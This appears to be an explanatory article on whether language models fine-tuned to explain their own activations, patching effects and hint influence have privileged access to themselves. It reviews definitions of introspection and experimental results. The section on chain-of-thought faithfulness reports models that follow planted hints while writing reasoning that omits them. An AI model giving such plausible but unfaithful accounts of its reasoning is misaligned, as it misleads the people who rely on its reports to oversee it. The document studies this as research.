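# Does training a language model to explain itself show that it has privileged access to its own computations?

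## What does it mean for a language model to have privileged access to itself?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for every token, drawing on the tokens that came before. The list computed at one layer for one token is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The rules that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training on a narrower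 set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers a developer wants.

A developer can print out every activation and still not know why the model answered as it did. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the activations, which is slow and takes specialised tools. Since models handle ordinary language, an obvious shortcut is to ask them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the practical appeal is that anyone can ask a follow-up question in a chat window without access to the model's internals. Several groups have fine-tuned models to answer such questions about themselves, and in a number of these studies a model explains itself better than another model explains it. Researchers often take this gap as evidence of privileged access, meaning that the model has a source of information about itself that an outside observer with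 comparable data lacks.

The target model is the one whose behaviour or activations need explaining, and the explainer model is the one researchers train to explain them. "Self-explanation" means only that the explainer is the target itself or a fine-tuned copy of it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *Would this change your answer?* that they use the term without implying introspection. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that they use it loosely, because they keep the target fixed and fine-tune a copy, whose outputs then drift away from the target's.

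### How a plausible explanation can be false

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The text usually reads like a sensible argument, but it can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style problems, and planted a hint for a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. On 40 of the problems, the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each of these, the researchers selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A reader finds reasons for (B) drawn from the subject matter and cannot tell that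 the model would have chosen (B) less often without the hint.

Comparing a model's answers to a prompt with and without a hint shows what caused the answer, which reading alone cannot do. In the simplest case, from *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the correct explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. This hint setting is widely used in the field. An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the behaviour, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.

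Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve open-weight reasoning models. These rates depend partly on who or what classifies the responses. In earlier work that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that spanned almost 13 percentage points.

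Researchers disagree about what an omitted hint proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an account can be incomplete without being false, since any short text must compress a computation spread over many layers and tokens. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues also have evidence that supports this view. They cut each hint-driven chain of thought off after its first sentence, its second and so on, pasted the fragment under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The longer the fragment, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer, usually with no single sentence responsible. The written steps therefore did push the model towards the hinted answer, but they left out the hint that had influenced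 them. Either way, the explanation misleads a reader who wants to know whether the model would give the same answer without the hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that nobody should treat such text as an account of the model's reasoning without separate verification.

If removing the hint reveals the correct explanation, researchers can also collect thousands of correct explanations and fine-tune a model on them to make its explanations more accurate. If the model then learns to give the right answer about new hints, whether it has learned to introspect depends on how introspection is defined.

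### Four definitions of introspection

In philosophy, privileged access is the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to judge from what you do and say.

Anyone who has a language model's parameters can copy it, run it and read every activation. Privileged access for a model therefore has to mean an advantage over some particular observer, not access to information that other people couldn't get even in principle. Much of the disagreement between definitions is about who that observer should be.

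*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection using another language model as the observer. A model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails this test, since a developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may also fail, because M2 could draw the same conclusion if the training data contain many corrections of M1's sums. In practice, M2 never receives all of M1's training data. The researchers instead train both models on examples of M1's behaviour, assume that this is roughly equivalent, and test which model better predicts M1's responses to new prompts. The definition rules out certain sources for M1's report but does not identify the source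 M1 used. One candidate is self-simulation, in which M1 works out internally what it would answer and derives the requested property from that answer.

Li and colleagues extend the comparison from a model's outputs to its internals. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They test it on internal features, the effects of changed activations and the influence of parts of a prompt. When a question concerns an activation, the other explainer receives that activation too, so it isn't hidden the way one person's hunger is hidden from another. If the other explainer does worse, it is worse at interpreting numbers that both models receive.

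In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. In one of their examples, a model writes a sentence and then judges from it whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient whose temperature is taken during sleep, and who wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The lightweight definition would count that as introspection, which seems wrong. They propose instead that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same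 amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. Judging sampling temperature from one's own sentence fails this test because anyone can read the sentence. The test is also much harder to pass than outpredicting M2, because a model could outpredict every rival language model and still fail if a simple statistical classifier did as well.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept privileged access as a necessary condition for introspection but deny that outperforming an observer, however strong, is sufficient. They also require the report to come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state and not only about the input. Dependence on internal states is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that labels a film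 review as negative uses its own internal representation of sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation passes a threshold might be right nearly every time, for a reason located inside the model, but it would not be monitoring anything in their sense. Self-simulation does not meet the requirement either, since the model would only be extracting a property from an ordinary answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers have not settled what makes one state a representation of another.

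Results that seem contradictory may therefore be compatible. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning over a model's own policy, roughly its dispositions to respond, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. Song and colleagues found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. Neither finding refutes the other, because the two studies concerned different facts and used different tests.

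### Four claims that the word runs together

Some researchers have begun to take the word apart. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a report to be accurate and also grounded, which means that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may only be repeating its training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, likewise reserve "introspection" for reports that both match the behaviour and arise from the process they describe. For self-explanations that come out of training, four claims need separate evidence:

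- **Accuracy:** the report is correct.
- **Self-advantage:** the model explains or predicts itself better than another model does.
- **Causation:** the computation that the report describes is what causes the report.
- **Generality:** all this also holds for kinds of question that nobody tested.

Describing itself accurately is already an achievement for a model, because a model can follow a rule that it can't report. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. An early version's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices.

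However, a model can explain itself accurately without having a self-advantage. In the planted-hint example, a model might follow hints on hard questions and ignore them on easy ones. If researchers fine-tune a copy of that model to say whether the answer would change without the hint, the copy learns the pattern and is usually right. A different model fine-tuned on the same examples learns the same pattern and is right about the original model just as often.

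Now suppose the questions are about law and the other model knows too little law to tell a hard question from an easy one. The copy then has a clear self-advantage, but it comes from knowing law. An experimenter could show this by altering the activations of the target and the copy in the same way, so that the hint no longer changes the answer. The question is as hard as before, so the copy still reports that the answer would change. The hint's effect on the answer therefore isn't what produces the report. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, warn more generally that when two models differ in training data or built-in tendencies, one may predict itself better for that reason alone.

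A model's report might derive from the computation it describes even if another model can guess the same thing from an obvious pattern in the questions. The two models would then tie, but the tie would not show that the first model lacks introspection. Comparing explainers tests whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, while intervening on its activations tests whether its report depends on the computation it describes, so a negative result in one does not settle the other.

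Evidence that an internal state caused a report also doesn't meet the stricter demand that Singh and colleagues make, which is that the report come from a second-order representation of that state. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it normally would, and then says "love". The report is correct and the internal state caused it, yet the model need not have registered anything about that state before saying the word.

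Finally, even if the copy passes the intervention test, meaning that its report changes to match when the hint's effect is blocked, it has passed for only one kind of hint in one kind of exam question. It may still do no better than guessing when asked whether it refused a request because of the user's stated occupation. Training results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for chains of thought from which a second model could predict their answers to altered prompts. The second model's accuracy rose by 35 points for planted cues, but by only 2 for broader changes to the question, such as asking about a different entity or turning "most" into "least". The gains also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer rather than for it.

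## How are models trained to explain their own computations?

To train a model to explain its own computations, researchers need thousands of questions about those computations and their correct answers. Li and colleagues took the answers from interpretability experiments. They ran each experiment on the target model, described the result in words, and trained an explainer model to produce that description without running the experiment.

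Some of the questions ask what a direction in the model's activations represents. Others ask what the model would answer if someone replaced one of its activations or deleted a hint from its prompt. Most of the experiments use two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each with about eight billion parameters.

### From an experiment to a training example

Call the target model $M$, and let $q$ be a question about it, such as whether its answer would change without the hint. An interpretability procedure $T$, which can be any experiment whose outcome fits into a sentence, supplies the correct explanation $y = T(M, q)$. The explainer receives $q$ and has to produce $y$. Training adjusts the explainer's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

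$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,y)} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q,\, y_{<i}), \qquad y = T(M, q)$$

Here $y_i$ is the explanation's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This loss is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use when they first train a model to predict text. If the next token of the correct explanation is "France" and the explainer gives it a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

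The loss depends only on the words of the explanation, so any method of producing the same words gets the same loss. The explainer might use computations that resemble the target's, or it might rely on regularities in the questions. Li and colleagues test the explainer on questions that were not in its training data to see whether it has learned more than its training examples.

The formula also doesn't require the explainer to be related to the target. For self-explanation, the researchers train a copy of $M$, and for comparison they train a different model on the same questions and answers. $M$ itself stays fixed, so the labels remain true of it.

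In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), an essay on the wider research programme, the study's first author, Belinda Li, explains the problem with using one model as both target and explainer. Training the model to explain itself might change its behaviour so much that the original explanations were no longer correct. Researchers would then have to produce new labels during training, or keep the old ones and hope that the behaviour did not shift too far.

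### Describing features

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which defines a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own, so interpretability researchers look for directions that do. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates every activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

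$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

For any token, nearly all the coefficients $a_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction $v_i$ a feature, and a feature is active on a token if its coefficient for that token is above zero. Suppose one feature is active almost only on "Hamlet", "Macbeth" and the title of a sonnet. A reasonable description of it would be "references to works by Shakespeare".

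Li and colleagues used features from LlamaScope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Each autoencoder has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of values in an activation. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts data about such features. A language model wrote each description based on what the texts that most activated the feature seemed to have in common. Neuronpedia covered 31 of the model's 32 layers, and the researchers held out 50 features from each of those layers for testing.

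An explainer cannot read a direction as text, so the researchers insert the direction's numbers into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. This is possible because a language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, and in Llama-3.1-8B this list is as long as an activation. The explainer receives a question such as "What does feature v mean at layer 12?", with the feature's 4,096 numbers in place of "v" and a marker on either side. In the Shakespeare example, the label would be the description above.

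Li and colleagues score the explainer's descriptions in two ways. In the first, a language model judge compares each description with Neuronpedia's label for the feature and rates the match from 1 to 5. Under the judge's instructions, "mentions of Shakespeare's plays" gets a 5 if the label is "references to works by Shakespeare", and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 if the label is "references to music". In the second, which does not use the label, a model called a simulator reads the new description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some sample texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Li and colleagues multiply both scores so that the maximum is 100.

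The simulator also allowed the researchers to test explainers on two kinds of vectors that have no label. The first kind was full activations, taken while Llama read ordinary web text. A full activation is harder to describe than a feature because it mixes many features, and the explainers had trained only on single features. The second kind was the difference between the activations for two similar prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. If one prompt is about Paris and the other about Rome, subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share and leaves what distinguishes them.

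Two baselines show how far one can get without training an explainer. Nearest-neighbour lookup finds the training feature that points in the most similar direction and copies its description:

$$\text{description}(v) = D\big(\arg\max_{v_i \in S} \langle v_i, v\rangle\big)$$

$S$ is the set of training features, $D$ returns the stored description of a feature, and $\langle v_i, v\rangle$ is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. One version of this baseline searches all layers, and another searches only the layer the vector came from. The other baseline, SelfIE, uses the target model without extra training. The researchers insert the vector into a sentence that begins "The meaning of the word 'v' is", let the model finish it, and take the best of five attempts. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, a later paper on the same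 technique, calls this untrained approach unpredictable because it sometimes produces plausible but made-up explanations.

The simulator scores for explanations of Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of the target, all parameters trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Copy of the target, LoRA | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
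| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained target (SelfIE) | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 43.3 | – | – |

The copy did as well with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, as it did with full fine-tuning. On held-out features, the copy scored 4.5 points higher than Qwen. It also scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's labels, and Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels.

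The gap widens on the vectors that the explainers had not trained on. The copy scored 49.7 on full activations, more than twice Qwen's 21.1, and 32.0 on activation differences, against Qwen's 12.3. But Llama already scored 43.3 on full activations before this training. Training on features added about six points there and eleven on activation differences. After the same training, Qwen scored much lower on full activations than the untrained Llama, and lower than a nearest-neighbour lookup. What Qwen had learned about Llama's features helped it describe other features but carried over poorly to the activations that Llama produces when it reads text.

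Using a larger model as the explainer did not make up for its differences from the target. Llama-3.1-70B has about nine times as many parameters as the target. Its activations have 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096, so the researchers had to add a projection, a layer that converts the target's vectors into a form the larger model can take in. When the projection started from random numbers, the larger model did worse than Qwen on held-out features and on full activations. When the researchers first trained the projection to align the two models' activations, the larger model matched the copy on held-out features but stayed well behind elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's. Other results support this conclusion. Two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, came within a few points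 of the copy, and in a smaller test on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the explainers from the target's own family did best.

The explainer made little use of the layer number in the question. On 100 test prompts, about 77% of the first ten tokens of each description stayed the same when the researchers left out the layer, and about 75% when they gave a wrong one. They suggest that features from different layers may lie in roughly similar spaces, which would let the explainer describe a direction without being given its layer. The lookup results partly fit this explanation. Searching all layers worked better than searching one for held-out features, but worse for full activations and activation differences.

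### How many examples does the explainer need?

Producing each feature description takes compute, because a language model has to read a set of texts and summarise them. Li and colleagues therefore trained explainers on subsets of the data and measured how their judge scores rose as the subsets grew. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen and 55% for nearest-neighbour lookup, each relative to its own final score. With this little training, the Llama copy's score was 92.9% of that of a lookup across all layers that could use every training feature, and 77.4% of that of a fully trained Qwen.

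The full lookup had a judge score of 58.5, so the percentages correspond to scores of about 54 for the lightly trained copy, 76 for the fully trained copy and 70 for the fully trained Qwen. The untrained target scored 40.1, so the first 0.8% of the data added about 14 of the 36 points gained from training, and the model's ability before training accounts for much of the 71%. Qwen lacked this advantage, and both it and the lookup needed between 1,000 and 10,000 examples per layer to beat the untrained Llama.

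Self-explanation still requires considerably less labelled data. A self-explainer trained on about 1,000 labelled features performed about as well as a lookup with about 32,000 per layer. When the researchers used simulator scores, the self-explainer also needed fewer examples than Qwen or the lookup for features, full activations and activation differences.

Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model already has circuits that turn activations into words, since it writes text that way, so training may only have to teach it to use them consistently on inserted vectors. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* lends this some support. Its method trains an adapter of only a few thousand numbers on the same sort of data, pairs of vectors and descriptions. The adapter feeds each vector back into the model it came from, and this was enough to make the explanations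 reliable. Because the adapter is so small, most of the ability to put the vectors into words must already have been in the model.

### Predicting what happens when an activation is replaced

A description covers what a feature seems to encode, but the model might never use that information. To test whether it does, experimenters use activation patching, in which they replace an activation with one from another input and observe whether the output changes.

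One of the study's examples begins with the prompt "Rome is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers: France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown. Suppose that Llama answers "Italy". The experimenter also runs the prompt with "Paris" in place of "Rome" and records the activations at the city's name over a block of layers, for example the first eight. Then the experimenter runs the Rome prompt again and, at the word "Rome" in those layers, substitutes the average of the activations recorded for Paris. If $x$ is the Rome prompt, $x'$ the Paris prompt, $t$ the token and $\ell_{1:k}$ the block of layers, the patched answer is

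$$M\big(x;\; h_{\ell_{1:k},\,t}(x) \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}(h_{\ell_{1:k},\,t}(x'))\big)$$

Everything after that point runs as usual. If the model now answers "France", the label is that the most likely output would change to "France". If it still answers "Italy", the label is that the output would stay "Italy".

The explainer receives the Rome prompt, the averaged vector (inserted in place of a word), the layers and the token, but not the Paris prompt. To derive "France" from the computation, it would have to identify the vector as representing Paris and work out that a replacement at this token and in these layers is enough to change the answer.

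Whether a replacement changes the answer depends heavily on where it happens. In the training data for Llama, replacing the activation at the last token of the subject ("Rome" in the example) changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 cases when the replacement covered the first eight layers. When it covered the last eight, the answer changed in only 64 of 178 cases, presumably because the model had already passed the information on to later tokens. Li and colleagues searched all token positions and blocks of layers, with eight layers to a block for Llama and nine for Qwen. They then selected examples so that about half of the answers changed, because most replacements in an unselected sample would not change the answer, and an explainer could score well by nearly always predicting no change. For Llama this left about 13,500 examples for training and 5,600 for testing.

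Each explanation has two parts, so the researchers report three scores. The has-changed score measures how well the explainer predicts whether the answer would change. It averages the F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, over changed and unchanged cases, so an explainer that always gives the same verdict gets about 33. Content match is the percentage of cases in which the explainer correctly names the answer after the replacement. Exact match requires both parts to be right.

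| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has changed (F1) | Content match |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

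Without training, each model was exactly right about itself in 5% of cases or fewer, even though the researchers had written the prompts so that its replies nearly always had the required form. After training, each target's own copy explained it best on all three scores. The copy of Qwen led by about ten points in exact match, and the copy of Llama by about seven. Llama's lead came mostly from naming the new answer, since it was only 2.4 points ahead of Qwen in predicting whether the answer would change at all.

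The size of these leads should also be compared with how much the explainers relied on the inserted vector. Leaving the vector out lowered the copies' exact-match scores by only three or four points, and leaving out the layer numbers or the token made even less difference. Li and colleagues think the explainer can recover the layer numbers and the token from what remains. To test this, they trained Llama to state which token and layers a vector had come from, given only the vector and the text, and it was right 98.7% of the time.

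### Predicting what happens when a hint is removed

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on the hint setting, using MMLU questions with a hint for a randomly chosen one of the four options. For this task they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama.

The explainer reads the question with the hint and must predict whether and how Llama's answer would change without it. If Llama answers B with "Hint: B" and C without it, the label is that the most likely output would change to C. If Llama answers B either way, the label is that the output would remain B.

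The explainer sees only text that the target also saw, since no vector is inserted here. A copy of the target might predict the answer without the hint by working out what it would have answered itself. To predict Llama's answer, a different model would have to learn, from the training examples, where Llama's knowledge and susceptibility to hints differ from its own.

The same wording did not affect the two models equally, so the researchers gave Qwen a more explicit hint, "Hint: The answer is B", to get enough changed and unchanged answers for each target. In the test set, removing the hint changed 37% of Llama's answers and 67% of Qwen's. Each target had 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples.

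| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has changed (F1) | Content match |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Copy of Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.6 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.2 | 53.2 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 58.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 59.4 | 48.3 |
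| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 21.0 | 45.5 | 36.7 |

Qwen learned to explain itself well, but Llama did not. Qwen also explained Llama better than the copy of Llama did. The copy named the right answer in 24.9% of cases, about the same as random guessing among four options. Qwen named Llama's answer almost twice as often, and its exact-match score was nearly double the copy's.

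Li and colleagues still see evidence of privileged access in these results when they hold the explainer constant and vary the target. Each model explained itself better than it explained the other, with exact-match scores of 18.2 against 14.6 for Llama and 62.7 against 33.1 for Qwen. They think privileged access has a large effect on how well an explainer does, but that a big enough difference in ability can outweigh it. They also point out that Llama, despite being the weaker explainer overall, came close to Qwen in predicting whether Llama's answer would change (58.2 against 59.4).

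The researchers considered fine-tuning necessary because the untrained models were poor at predicting how their answers would change without a hint. Removing the hint changed untrained Qwen's answer in about two thirds of cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4%. It therefore correctly predicted its answer in 91.0% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 14.3% of those where it changed. Untrained Llama had a higher content match than the trained copy, at 36.7, but it repeated the hinted option 81.9% of the time. This is often correct because when an answer stays the same without the hint, the hint usually agreed with it. Training made Llama about 13 points better at predicting whether its answer would change, but did not teach it to predict what the new answer would be.

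### What Li and colleagues conclude

Li and colleagues conclude that, for feature descriptions, models are "better explained by fine-tuned versions of themselves than by other models", and they attribute this to privileged access. They call their experiments on patching and hints preliminary, and conclude from them that privileged access extends to other tasks but "requires a certain model capacity", and that some models may be poor at explaining certain kinds of computation, whichever model they are explaining. In summarizing the whole study, they claim only that the explainers' success on new questions is partly due to privileged access, and that using a model to explain itself "generally" works better. They present trained explanations as a complement to existing interpretability methods, which also have to supply the training labels.

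They leave open how the advantage depends on the explainer's ability, the complexity of the target and the difficulty of the task. They also propose two extensions. The first is to keep explainer and target identical throughout training, so that the model always explains its current self. The second is to reverse the training and change a model's behaviour to match an explanation. A developer could describe how a model ought to decide, then train it until the description is true.

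In her essay, Li calls the findings "early empirical results" and says that training for introspection has proved possible "in narrow tasks". She warns that models may be able to answer many training questions with simple rules of thumb. For example, anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model could learn to pick them out without introspecting. Researchers therefore have to choose their questions carefully for both training and testing.

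She still expects privileged access to hold for many other kinds of explanation, because a model has direct access to all of its own computations, while an external explainer receives only what researchers pass to it, such as a single activation. An external model must also first learn to translate the target's activations into its own, whereas a model explaining itself can reuse its existing mechanisms for processing language.

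## Is the advantage due to self-access or to similarity between models?

Li's essay gives a reason to expect a self-advantage: another model has to learn to translate the target's activations, while a copy can read them as they are. Singh and colleagues object that such an advantage is a consequence of the architecture and not evidence of introspection, because a model works in its own format by construction, whereas any other explainer needs extra alignment. Similarly, most people read their own shorthand faster than a stranger does, but that isn't introspection, and a colleague who learned the same system might read it just as well.

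The copy's wide lead over Qwen directly supports the practical claim that a developer who wants to explain a model's activations should start from a copy of that model. The objection applies only to the access claim, that the copy has a source of information about the target that other models lack. Supporting that claim would also require the copy to beat a different model that uses nearly the same format.

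### A different model that explains the target equally well

Li and colleagues chose explainers that differ from Llama-3.1-8B in as few ways as possible. The closest is Llama-3-8B, Meta's previous model of the same size. The two have the same architecture and a very similar training history, except that Llama-3.1-8B also trained on longer texts and on more languages.

After training on the same feature descriptions, Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did. Its simulator scores were slightly lower than the copy's on held-out features (44.6 against 45.1) and full activations (49.3 against 49.7). It scored slightly higher on activation differences (32.4 against 32.0) and in the judge's ratings (77.0 against 76.2). Each gap is smaller than the standard error of either score. A copy trained with LoRA has a small lead over Llama-3-8B on full activations (50.6 against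 49.3) and activation differences (34.0 against 32.4), but the two differ in training method as well as model.

The privileged access hypothesis therefore fails for feature descriptions if "other models" includes close relatives. Li and colleagues summarise the result as a weaker claim, that a target's features are best explained by "itself and its variants". A copy differs little from a variant, because it stops being identical to the target as soon as its training begins. The practical claim still holds, because a developer who has the target's parameters can always make a copy, and Llama-3-8B does no better than the copy.

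### How similar are the activations?

To find out whether similarity predicts how well a model explains the target, Li and colleagues measured it in two ways. The first compares the activations that the explainer $E$ and the target $M$ compute for the same text $x$, at the same layer $\ell$ and token $t$, by averaging their dot products:

$$s_{\text{dot}}(E, M) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\big[\langle h^{E}_{\ell,t}(x),\, h^{M}_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle\big]$$

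The second uses the target's features. For each feature $v$, the researchers took the texts that activate it most, computed how strongly each model's activations point in the direction $v$ at every token, and correlated the two series:

$$s_{\text{pattern}}(E, M) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid v}\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{E}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle,\ \langle h^{M}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle\big)\big]$$

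The table gives both measures as percentages, followed by the simulator scores.

| Explainer | Dot product | Feature pattern | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6 | 93.7 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3 | 88.6 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
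| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

On full activations and activation differences, the explainers' scores follow the exact order of their similarity to the target, but on held-out features Llama-3.1-70B scores highest despite its moderate similarity. Four models are a small sample for a correlation. The two most similar models also share the target's size, architecture and most of its training, so the ranking alone cannot show that similar activations make a model a good explainer.

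Qwen and Llama, which were trained separately, could also encode the same information about a text in activations whose similarity is near zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the space these activations occupy has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the parameters that read from it, and leave the model's computation unchanged. The figures in the table mainly show whether an explainer could use the target's activations without conversion, which Singh and colleagues say a copy can do automatically.

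Researchers disagree about whether separately trained models encode the same information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, there is good support for the view that they develop similar algorithms, but less that their representations converge, since recent studies have found the usual similarity measurements fragile. If Llama and Qwen encode the same information in different formats, a good enough translation should remove the copy's advantage, but if they encode different information, some of the advantage will remain after any translation.

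### What a translation layer changes

Llama-3.1-70B provides a partial test, since Li and colleagues trained it both with a randomly initialized projection and with a pre-trained one. For each layer of the target, they pre-trained a projection $\Pi_\ell$ on ordinary web text to minimize $\lVert h^{E}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell h^{M}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2$.

The pre-trained projection raised the larger model's score on held-out features from 39.5 to 45.2, close to the 45.6 of the copy that the researchers had also trained with LoRA. On full activations, the score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 56% of the gap to the copy's 50.6. On activation differences, it rose from 12.2 to 20.6, closing 39% of the gap to the copy's 34.0.

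This is better evidence for the similarity explanation than the ranking of explainers, because the researchers changed the projection and kept the model the same. Self-access can't explain the difference between two projections used with the same Llama-3.1-70B. The remaining gap of about 17 points on full activations is harder to interpret. The projection was a rough translation, since dot-product similarity was still only 21.5% afterwards, and a better one might close the gap. Alternatively, the larger model might lack something that the copy has.

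The experiment also affects how to interpret the copy's lead over Qwen. Qwen's projection started from random numbers too, and Li and colleagues pre-trained one only for Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen therefore had to learn the translation from the same examples that taught it to describe features, and its score of 21.1 on full activations reflects that extra learning. The difference between 21.1 and the copy's 49.7 shows how much a developer gains by starting from a copy, not how large the effect of self-access is.

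In early experiments, the explainers poorly described features from other components of the target, whose outputs are not the layer activations used in the main study. Format seems to have mattered here too. Li and colleagues suspect that a vector has to go into the same type of location it came from. If so, even a copy of the target has trouble explaining the target's computations when it receives the vectors in an unfamiliar form.

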